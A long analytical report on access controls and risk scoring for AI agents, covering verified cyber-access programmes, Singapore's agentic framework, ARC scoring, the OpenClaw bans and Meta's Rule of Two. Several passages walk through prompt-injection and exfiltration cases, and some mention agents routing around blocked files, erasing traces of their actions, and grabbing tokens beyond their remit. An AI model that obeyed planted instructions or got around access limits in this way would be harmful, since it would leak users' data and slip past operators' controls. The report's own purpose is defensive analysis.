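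Some activities are forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, and anything the user describes as malicious. Anthropic normally keeps members' data for 30 days to look for misuse, but some customers with an existing exemption can avoid this.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organisations and covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red is only for organisations and covers advanced security assessments. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red.

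Neither level removes every safeguard. When OpenAI described the programme in May, it still blocked verified defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malicious software and exploiting other people's systems. It also warned that it might limit access for customers who want it to retain none of their data, because it could not see how they used the most permissive models.

### What verification can establish

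An identity check confirms that an applicant is a real person, and a business check confirms that a company exists. Certificates and past reports are good evidence that a team tests security for a living. Together, these checks and documents make anonymous misuse harder and give the provider someone to hold responsible if monitoring detects an attack.

These checks do not establish that a particular request is authorised. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this is a promise about future behaviour. A certified tester can still attack the wrong company, by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards.

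A thief who takes over a verified account is trusted as much as its owner, so both companies have tightened account security. Since 1 October, OpenAI has required individual members to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present when they sign in. From 15 December, Anthropic will require sign-in methods that resist phishing, even for Defense Access. These measures help protect against outsiders but do little about a malicious member of staff.

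Verification can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its checks for Daybreak Blue, removed the affected individuals' access and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Even when verification works, an agent's honest mistakes and overeager actions still need other controls.

### The cost to independent researchers and small firms

Even ordinary questions can trigger the safeguards. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request and directed Helton to the verification form.

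Applying for verification does not always help. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, is by a security researcher at a large company who had passed Anthropic's verification instantly. OpenAI's identity check also succeeded, but OpenAI's system still turned the researcher down. Support staff could not take the matter further, and OpenAI confirms that they can neither override a decision nor explain the checks behind it. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user whose requests kept failing applied to Anthropic, which referred the user back to Cursor. Cursor replied that its enterprise customers would get verification first.

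These individual complaints cannot show how common the problem is, but some of the disadvantage comes from the written rules. Neither company lets individuals apply for the higher level, however skilled they are. A small testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with one public proof of its work, such as credit for discovering a recent vulnerability. Without that, it needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of a recent job, which a new one-person consultancy cannot provide.

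Security firms that work for clients face further restrictions. Anthropic's normal approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a testing firm needs separate approval for each service it sells. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model instructions directly. OpenAI's Daybreak is similarly for internal use, although Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets vetted security vendors use GPT-5.5 in what they sell. A large company with its own security team faces few of these problems.

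### How far open-weight models weaken the restriction

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it without verifying their identity. The developer cannot monitor the use or recall the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received. Even when an open-weight model does refuse, users can modify it so that it stops refusing. If such a model is capable enough for an attacker, the vetting of users at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly inconveniences defenders.

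How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months. The best open-weight model in that analysis was GLM-5.3.

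A single comparison of scores can make the gap look much wider. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The two kinds of measurement are compatible, because a large difference in scores can correspond to only a few months of progress when the leading models improve quickly.

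The gap can close quickly. In December the AI Security Institute reported that the next version of Kimi, K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. So about seven months after Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, anyone could download a model that roughly matched Mythos Preview's successor on these tests. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network, and Anthropic has stronger models now.

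The companies had anticipated this. In February OpenAI expected capable open-weight models to arrive soon, and in June Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. On this evidence, restricting access to a model delays attackers by about half a year.

The delay helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and attackers with later open-weight models can't exploit any that the partners fixed in time. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching the flaws. A published fix can also help attackers until users install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, before the fixed version reached users.

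The danger may no longer be hypothetical. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the cyber risks of open models after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that became known as "Black October". However, a disclosure is not an attack, and successful defensive work would also lead to more disclosures.

A provider's restrictions therefore need to be temporary. Once an open-weight model can do something equally well, refusing to do it for unverified customers provides very little protection and still hinders defenders. OpenAI's practice of relaxing the conditions on older models while keeping them strict on new ones fits this well.

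### Private companies as gatekeepers

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers" because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Two of the original Glasswing partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and rivals outside the programme could not buy the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so they vet companies that may compete with them.

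OpenAI responds that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposes objective criteria, such as identity checks, and wants to automate more of the process over time. This would reduce favouritism, but OpenAI would still choose the criteria. Not all of its current criteria are objective, since they include the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Because nobody will explain the decision, an unsuccessful applicant has little chance of showing that OpenAI misjudged this ability.

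Anthropic replies that the narrow access was temporary. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best tools, and its October expansion was a step towards providing them. It has also suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be best suited to run large security projects in the medium term. For now Anthropic makes the decisions itself, with the US government involved at the highest level, and it can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

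## Singapore's framework and the ARC rubric: risk judged by a set of factors

The PocketOS agent fell outside the high-risk rules of both the AI Act and the model providers, so only the company using it had to decide whether it should have access to a live database. Singapore's government has written guidance for organisations in that position. Organisations that follow it rate a proposed use of an agent on a list of factors, then decide for themselves whether to go ahead.

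Minister Josephine Teo launched Singapore's framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The current text is version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. It dates from May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

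### The factors

Five of the factors concern the impact of an error. IMDA starts with how much error the work can tolerate, which is much less for an agent that executes financial transactions than for one that summarises internal meetings. Access to personal or confidential data raises the impact, especially if the agent remembers the data between sessions. So does access to outside systems, because the agent can leak data to them or overload them with requests. The scope of the agent's actions also matters, because an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, and one with a few fixed tools can do less than one that can operate any program on a computer. The fifth factor is whether the action can be reversed, since a meeting scheduled at the wrong time is easy to move but an email to a customer cannot be unsent.

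The other factors concern likelihood. An agent that plans its own work is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure, and a long task that needs fine judgement offers more chances for error than picking the action points out of a transcript. Access to outside systems counts here too, because untrusted web pages can carry prompt injections. In May IMDA added two factors: the complexity of the whole system, for example when several agents hand work to each other, and whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent, which limits what the customer can see and control.

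The list overlaps heavily with the factors in Article 7(2) of the AI Act. IMDA expects the organisation to limit the agent's access first and then judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Ordinary software with fixed steps may suit some jobs better than any agent. IMDA sets no weights or threshold, so a bank and a games studio can treat the same agent differently. That is sensible, but it also means that a manager who badly wants the agent can probably justify it.

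In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a business automation company, turned such factors into a rule. It scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which includes production deployments and changes to security or permissions.

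Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier because it can reverse them. This choice looks doubtful, because withdrawing access from the wrong person does not take back what that person has already read.

### Where a person should approve

IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
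- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the reviewer to write down a reason. If the agent cannot reach a reviewer, the system should refuse the action by default.

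To detect approval fatigue, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes and how long they take. A reviewer who accepts everything within two seconds is probably not reading. (A very good agent would also produce few rejections, so the rate is hard to interpret without the times.)

Tencent applies some of this in CodeBuddy, the coding agent its engineers use. CodeBuddy can read files freely. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language before the user decides. Permanent approval is convenient but risky, since a familiar command can do something new. Tencent therefore monitors for suspicious variations. If a user has approved a command that downloads documentation and the agent later attaches a second command that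 writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again.

### ARC: turning the factors into a score

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) replaces this kind of open judgement with a scored form. Liu, Saxena and Asthana work at the Responsible AI Institute, which promotes AI governance. Their ARC is separate from the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework by Khoo, Foo and Lee, which has the same initials and comes from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency.

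An agent scores 1, 2 or 3 on each of ARC's twelve dimensions. For example, an agent might deploy code to a live service that a company's warehouse staff use to track stock. It takes changes that engineers have reviewed, runs the tests, installs the new version and watches for errors. An engineer can step in but does not approve each deployment. The agent can also run database migrations, which are scripts that change how the live database stores its records. A migration can delete a whole column of data, and this company has no separate backup.

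| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Scores 3 | This agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | A whole function | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or modifies content | Executes transactions | 2 |
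| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | Irreversible or cascading | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
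| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines some data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Tightly limited outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external routes | 1 |

The scores add up to 21, an average of 1.75. Without the migrations, the agent could undo a bad deployment by reinstalling the previous version, so it would score 1 for reversibility. The total would then be 19 and the average 1.58.

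### Average, sum or worst factor

Liu and colleagues use an average of 1.5 as the boundary between low and medium risk. They set no average for high risk, so the comparison below assumes 2.5, halfway between medium and high. Across twelve dimensions, these averages correspond to sums of 18 and 30.

| Version of the agent | Average | Sum | Worst factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can deploy and restore code | 1.58: medium | 19: medium | 2: medium |
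| Can also delete data for good | 1.75: medium | 21: medium | 3: high |
| The same, with three dimensions left out | 1.89: medium | 17: low | 3: high |

The power to destroy the company's stock records raises the average by only 0.17 and leaves the tier unchanged. In the last row, the scorer leaves persistence, control authority and aggregation risk blank because they seem irrelevant to deployment. The agent is as dangerous as before, but the three methods now put it in three different tiers.

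An average hides the irreversible power because it lets low risk on one factor offset high risk on another. That makes little sense here, since the stock records are no easier to restore when the agent has no other agents to supervise. An agent that scored 3 for reversibility and 1 on everything else would average 1.17, the same average that Liu and colleagues give a tool that only suggests the next line of code.

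The "critical dimension" approach avoids this problem. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension, or if it runs with full autonomy while the user only observes. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low-risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension. A system of several agents takes the tier of its riskiest agent.

Under these rules the average never changes the result, because it can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is above 1, and any such score already moves the agent out of the low tier. In practice, ARC rates an agent by its worst factor, although Liu and colleagues write that averaging helps to separate low from medium.

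The drawback of a worst-factor rule is that it rates many agents near the top of the risk scale. Of Liu and colleagues' seven example agents, four scored high and three medium. Even the code-suggestion tool scored medium, because it retains the current session and has access to confidential code. High-risk agents may need outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and the board's approval. If a company sent most of its agents to the board, the board would soon approve them without much thought.

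Liu and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find ARC too restrictive, but argue that flagging a danger early gives developers time to build safeguards, and that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. The second argument is right for irreversible deletion but much less convincing for long-term memory, which also scores 3 and would put an otherwise harmless assistant in the same tier.

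A better compromise is to let only a few factors override the rest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a document, called a profile, that records what a bank's agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those limits. The profile includes minimum safety conditions, and an agent that fails any of them cannot get a profile, however well it performs on average.

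### What goes wrong with a plain sum

A sum has a further weakness when it counts things with no upper limit, such as tools. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) demonstrates this with 17 simulated agents at a bank. The simplest version of its score multiplies an agent's impact (1 to 10) by its autonomy (1 to 5) and adds points for each tool. A tool that reads internal data adds half a point, and one that makes irreversible changes adds five.

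One of the agents indexes the bank's logs and documents. It has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools, so it scores 2 + 30 = 32. That ranks it above the agent that values loan collateral, which scores 29.

Narayanan and Nagaraj fix this by capping the tool points at 20, then weighting them at 40% and impact times autonomy at 60%. The indexing agent's score falls to 9.2, which is in the lowest tier (up to 15.2).

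But the corrected formula can also place an agent with irreversible powers in the lowest tier. If an agent has an impact of 9 and four tools that make irreversible changes, but a person approves every action, its autonomy is 1 and its score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4. That low rating is fair only if the person reads what they approve.

### How often agents do risky things

A rule that singles out the most dangerous uses is only practical if those uses are rare. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls offers some evidence that they are. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). It also rated autonomy from 1 to 10, with low scores for agents following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings in each group.

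The vast majority of calls were low-risk, and very few groups of calls combined high risk with high autonomy. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk. Among the published examples, hiding code that steals access keys inside seemingly ordinary features had the highest average risk, at 6.0, and scored 8.0 for autonomy. However, Anthropic believes many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

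About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. If the study's figure of 0.8% for irreversible calls is roughly right, requiring approval only for those calls would interrupt an agent about once in every 125 calls. IMDA's checkpoint for such actions therefore looks practical, provided that the system can recognise them.

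Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks and supervise less closely.

The figures have serious limits. Anthropic checked the ratings by hand and found that Claude had sometimes marked a person as involved when there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. But a customer may have had people reviewing the work in ways the data didn't show. The sample covers one provider's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and it over-represents long jobs because each of their many calls counts separately. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a rare and unusually dangerous use might not appear.

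The group averages can also hide the worst cases, just as an average of factors can. The group for live web applications could average 3.6 even if it contained thousands of typo fixes and a handful of changes that erased customers' orders. Anthropic warns that reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

### Disagreement between scorers

A main limitation of ARC, according to Liu and colleagues, is that two people may score the same agent differently. One of their own examples illustrates this. They give a typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, a 1 for action authority, but under their rubric, authority to execute transactions in full scores 3. A 3 would make the agent high-risk instead of medium-risk.

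The deployment agent's score can be disputed in the same way. Without migrations, it scored 1 for reversibility because it could reinstall the old version. Hsu and colleagues class any deployment to production as "irreversible and risk-amplifying", alongside changes to permissions. They have a point, since reinstalling old code does not cancel orders that a faulty version has already sent to suppliers. On their reading, the agent is high-risk even without migrations. Scorers using ARC's own supplement for coding assistants would also expect any agent with production access to fall in the high tier, but this expectation is not part of the calculation.

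More detailed definitions and having two people score each agent separately, then discuss their differences, would reduce such disagreements. Liu and colleagues have not measured how often scorers agree. They applied ARC to typical profiles rather than deployed systems, which shows how the scores are calculated but cannot establish whether agents in the high tier cause more harm.

Evidence can settle some disputes. In the profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose, every entry records whether someone measured it, took it from the system's settings or merely asserted it. If the policy allows only reading but the agent's credential also allows writing, the profile has to show the conflict. An agent counts as supervised only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time over proposals and sometimes reject them. The bank can test this by submitting wrong but harmless proposals and counting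 how many the reviewers catch.

### Arbitrary weights

Nobody has derived the weights in these schemes from records of actual harm. Narayanan and Nagaraj say they chose their cap on tool points for the simulation, and that a real bank would need to adjust it using its own data. They also chose the 60% weight on impact and autonomy. If it were 40%, with the tier boundaries at the same percentages of the maximum score, the agent that reports on the bank's capital would drop out of the highest-risk tier.

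An unweighted average has the same problem, because it gives every factor equal weight. ARC's worst-factor rule has no weights, but it treats a 3 for memory as equal to a 3 for reversibility. A company can at least check whether its decision depends on the weights by changing them and seeing which agents change risk level. Those agents need closer review by a person.

All these schemes also score sensitive data and outside access as separate items, though the danger may come from one agent having both. Meta's Rule of Two is based on this concern.

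### Scores that expire

A risk score describes an agent as it was when someone filled in the form. The warehouse agent moved from medium to high risk when it gained a single permission, which an administrator could grant in a minute. Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* places the risk in the growing gap between the deployment an organisation approved and the one it is running.

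The usual answer is to reassess the agent after any significant change. IMDA recommends defining the triggers in advance, such as a new model, a modified tool, a move into a different field or a drop in performance. Small changes to the agent's instructions can get a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. Hsu and colleagues go further by giving each profile an expiry date and a list of changes that void it sooner. Narayanan and Nagaraj would have software scan the agents' configuration files after every edit, so nobody has to remember to report a new tool.

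These methods work for changes that someone makes on purpose. The PocketOS agent found its access token on its own, and its list of tools did not need to change, so a scan of its configuration could easily have missed the new power.

Supervision can also weaken while the agent stays the same. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still paying some attention. Even so, an agent's autonomy score could need to rise from 1 in its first month of use to 2 by its sixth.

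An organisation can make reassessment easier by adding powers in stages. In October 2025, GovTech gave its own staff two coding agents, which they could use only on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It set up central logging and a list of approved connections before it began extending access to other government agencies.

### Permissions that follow the agent's record

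*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes a more automatic approach. Software continually recalculates an agent's score from its behaviour, and the agent's permissions expand or shrink with the score.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, where it can only read and list things, whatever its test results. From 41 points it can write, with human approval for high-risk actions. From 71 it can execute and modify, and the system flags anything unusual for review. Above 90 it has full access, and people review its actions only afterwards.

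To move up a tier, an agent must stay at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for all 50 actions. It moves down at once if its safety score falls below a set minimum or if the system detects a prompt injection. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tier by blocking forbidden tools and hiding them from the agent, so the limits apply whether or not the model follows instructions.

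AWS requires a minimum safety score that high scores elsewhere cannot offset. Without it, an agent with 0 for safety and full marks for everything else would average 80, enough for the second-highest tier. Reviewers' decisions also limit the safety score. If they reject 30% of what the agent proposes, the score cannot exceed 70.

This deals with expiry better than a form does. Any change to the agent's instructions, settings or tools triggers a new round of tests, including attempted prompt injections and data theft. A single unauthorised tool call during those attacks blocks the new version. In live use, the system mixes in a few test cases with known correct behaviour to check whether the agent still handles them properly.

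But a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. An agent that makes a catastrophic mistake once in every 1,000 actions has about a 95% chance of getting through any 50 without one. If it earned its score by reading files and making small edits, the record is even weaker evidence of how it handles deletion. AWS would capture the state of a system before each action so that the system can be restored, but restoring it cannot recall a payment or a leaked file. The warehouse company could reasonably use its agent's record to decide how freely the agent deploys ordinary code, and still require an engineer to approve every migration that deletes data, even at a score of 100.

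## The OpenClaw bans and Meta's Rule of Two: risk judged by combined access

In early 2026 several technology companies banned the AI agent OpenClaw from their work computers. They were worried about how much the agent could access on an employee's computer and what it could do from there. The model was not the problem, since OpenClaw runs on ordinary commercial models such as Claude.

### What OpenClaw can reach

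OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is a free, open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through WhatsApp, Slack or another chat service. As Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* explains, it forwards these instructions to a language model and can act on them with access to files, commands and a browser. It also remembers earlier tasks and can install its own tools, including "skills", extensions that other users share in an online marketplace.

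The access OpenClaw needs depends on the job. An employee of the network equipment company Cisco wanted to send it errands through Apple's iMessage, such as rebooking a restaurant table. This required permission to control the messaging app and read the whole disk. On a programmer's machine, the disk usually holds source code, saved logins and access tokens for cloud services. The employee compared the permission to a "master key" and started with safer jobs instead.

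Microsoft (2026) advised companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials", meaning that it can run code written by strangers while holding passwords and tokens that stay valid. Microsoft considered it unsuitable for a standard personal or work computer. IMDA warned in a case study that OpenClaw had few built-in security controls and that users should be ready to add their own.

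If a programmer adds OpenClaw to a team's chat channel, anyone the agent accepts instructions from may also be able to use the programmer's access. OpenClaw's security documentation is written for a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and warns against relying on the agent to separate users who might attack each other.

### Who banned it and why

Much of the public information about the American bans comes from a Wired report, which Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes at length. On 26 January Jason Grad, who runs the internet proxy company Massive, told its 20 employees to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work accounts. He called it "unvetted and high-risk for our environment" and gave the instruction before anyone at the company had installed it.

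Three days later, an employee of the software company Valere suggested OpenClaw in a chat channel for new technology, and the company's president quickly banned it. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, feared that OpenClaw, running on a developer's machine, could reach the company's cloud services and its clients' credit card details and code. He also worried that the agent was good at cleaning up some of its actions, which could make an incident hard to reconstruct.

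The evidence about Meta is weaker. In the same Wired report, an anonymous Meta executive said they had warned a team that anyone who ran OpenClaw on their usual work computer could lose their job. The executive thought the software was unpredictable and could cause a privacy breach. The warning suggests a rule for that team, but not necessarily for the whole company.

*AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reported that three South Korean companies had restricted OpenClaw: the internet companies Naver and Kakao, and Danggeun, a marketplace app also known as Karrot. Kakao confirmed on the record that it had restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices to protect its information assets, but the reports about Naver and Danggeun rely on unnamed industry sources. Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* adds that China's industry ministry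 had warned on 5 February that a badly configured copy could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks.

CloudOne Digital's public *Company-Wide Security Alert* says that OpenClaw can connect to email, read and write files, run commands and install extensions, which "creates an unacceptable security risk to CloudOne Digital systems and data". Staff may not install it on company devices, connect a personal device running it to the company's network, or give it any company information, including screenshots and meeting notes. Employees can apparently still run it at home, as long as it doesn't access anything belonging to the company.

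CloudOne Digital had to list the agent under several names and add "any related/associated tools". A ban by name also goes out of date quickly. By late March, Nvidia, Anthropic, Perplexity and Snowflake had announced products that competed with OpenClaw or made it easier for businesses to use, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*. A company that had banned OpenClaw without settling on a criterion would have to consider each of these products from scratch.

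### Trials on isolated machines

A week after its ban, Valere let its research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer. The researchers recommended limiting who could give it orders and putting a password on its control panel before connecting it to the internet. They concluded that users must "accept that the bot can be tricked". Pistone gave a team 60 days to find adequate safeguards and planned to give up on the tool if the team found none.

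Cisco invited about 40 employees who had already tried OpenClaw to describe their experiences to a senior executive. The employee who was wary of the master key ran OpenClaw from a separate account without administrator rights and kept its tools in a sandbox. That employee was impressed when it transcribed and summarised a five-hour video. Cisco recommends similar isolated pilots to other companies. It also sells software that blocks and monitors agents, so it gains if customers decide that OpenClaw is dangerous but manageable.

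Microsoft gave stricter advice, saying that a company that had to evaluate OpenClaw should run it on a separate computer or virtual machine, with its own low-privilege credentials and access only to non-sensitive data. The company should also monitor it continuously and be ready to rebuild the machine.

A rule that Meta's security researchers had published three months earlier fits most of these decisions, though the companies may simply have been reacting to unfamiliar software. A criterion that explains the decisions has to rule out OpenClaw on a work laptop but allow it on an isolated computer. Neither access to confidential data nor the ability to run commands can be the whole test, because an ordinary email program has the first and every coding agent has the second.

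### The Rule of Two

The rule in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection. Until researchers find a way to detect and refuse these attacks reliably, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of the following properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy input, such as web pages or emails from strangers;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
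- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If the job requires all three, a person must approve what the agent does, or the organisation must have another reliable way to check it.

A new session starts with a fresh context, the text the model works from. This matters because a planted instruction can stay in the context and take effect much later. Meta does allow an agent to swap properties during a session if the swap breaks the chain of attack. For example, an agent could research a problem on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate outside before it opens any internal system. Its context may still contain an attacker's instructions, but it can't send out what it finds.

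Meta based the rule partly on one for Google's Chromium browser project and partly on the "lethal trifecta" described by Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Such attacks are possible because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should obey.

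The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who cannot get any data out might still make the agent delete a database or change a payment. Meta's Rule of Two therefore adds the power to change things. Willison (2025) welcomed this addition as a neat solution in *New prompt injection papers*.

Willison prefers removing a property to filtering out attacks because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 95% of planted instructions. If an attacker sends 50 different emails and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real filters may do much worse against a determined attacker. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. For most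 of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was close to zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most failed more than 90% of the time.

### Applying the rule

On a work laptop, OpenClaw has all three properties because it reads incoming messages, can reach the user's files and credentials, and can run commands and send replies. In an example from Valere's researchers, a hacker emails someone whose agent summarises their inbox and includes instructions for the agent to share copies of files on the computer. On an empty spare machine, the agent might follow the same instructions but would have nothing worth stealing. An old work computer offers the same protection only if somebody has removed its saved logins and keeps it off the company's network.

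A coding agent that handles bug reports on a public project is a less obvious case. Anyone can file a report, so the agent reads untrusted input. Suppose its access token also opens the company's private repositories, and it can publish proposed fixes, known as pull requests. An attacker files what looks like a crash report and asks in it for a configuration file from a private repository "for comparison". The agent fetches the file and publishes it in a pull request, where the attacker can copy any passwords it contains. Willison describes a real flaw of this kind in GitHub's official connector for agents, which combined all three properties in a single tool.

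Removing any one property breaks this attack, but each choice has a different cost.

| Set-up | Reads untrusted input | Reaches sensitive systems or data | Changes things or communicates outside | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw on a work laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
| OpenClaw on an empty, isolated computer | Yes | No | Yes | Can run alone |
| Bug-report agent with access to private code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision |
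| Same agent, reading only staff reports | No | Yes | Yes | Can run alone |
| Same agent, with access only to a public test copy | Yes | No | Yes | Can run alone |
| Same agent, writing private drafts for a person to check | Yes | Yes | No | Can run alone |

Limiting the agent to staff reports defeats much of its purpose, because outsiders find many of the bugs. Having it write private drafts keeps it useful, but someone has to read them. Removing its access to private repositories is probably the best choice, since the agent rarely needs them to fix public code. The agent should work on a test copy because the public project may also be a sensitive system. If customers install software built from that code, an attacker who can change the code can harm them all without stealing any secrets.

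It can be hard to tell whether a property has really been removed. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection that runs to August 2026, contains several examples. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Even those emails could leak data to an attacker when opened, because they could contain images stored on an outside server.

To prevent leaks, Claude's tool for reading web pages was designed to refuse addresses that the model made up, but it could still follow links on pages it had already read. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find its user's profile by spelling out the name. Each page that Claude opened revealed another letter. The attack extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic later stopped the tool from following such links.

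Access to sensitive data can be just as hard to remove. Google's coding tool Antigravity was set not to open certain files, including one that held cloud credentials, but its model found that it could print that file with a shell command. Anyone applying the Rule of Two therefore has to consider everything an agent could do with its tools, including things nobody intended.

### Mistakes and overeager actions

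According to Fortune (2026), OpenClaw could leak data, carry out unintended commands or be hijacked by attackers. The Rule of Two addresses hijacking and the leaks that follow from it, but does much less about unintended commands, which an agent can carry out without an attacker's involvement.

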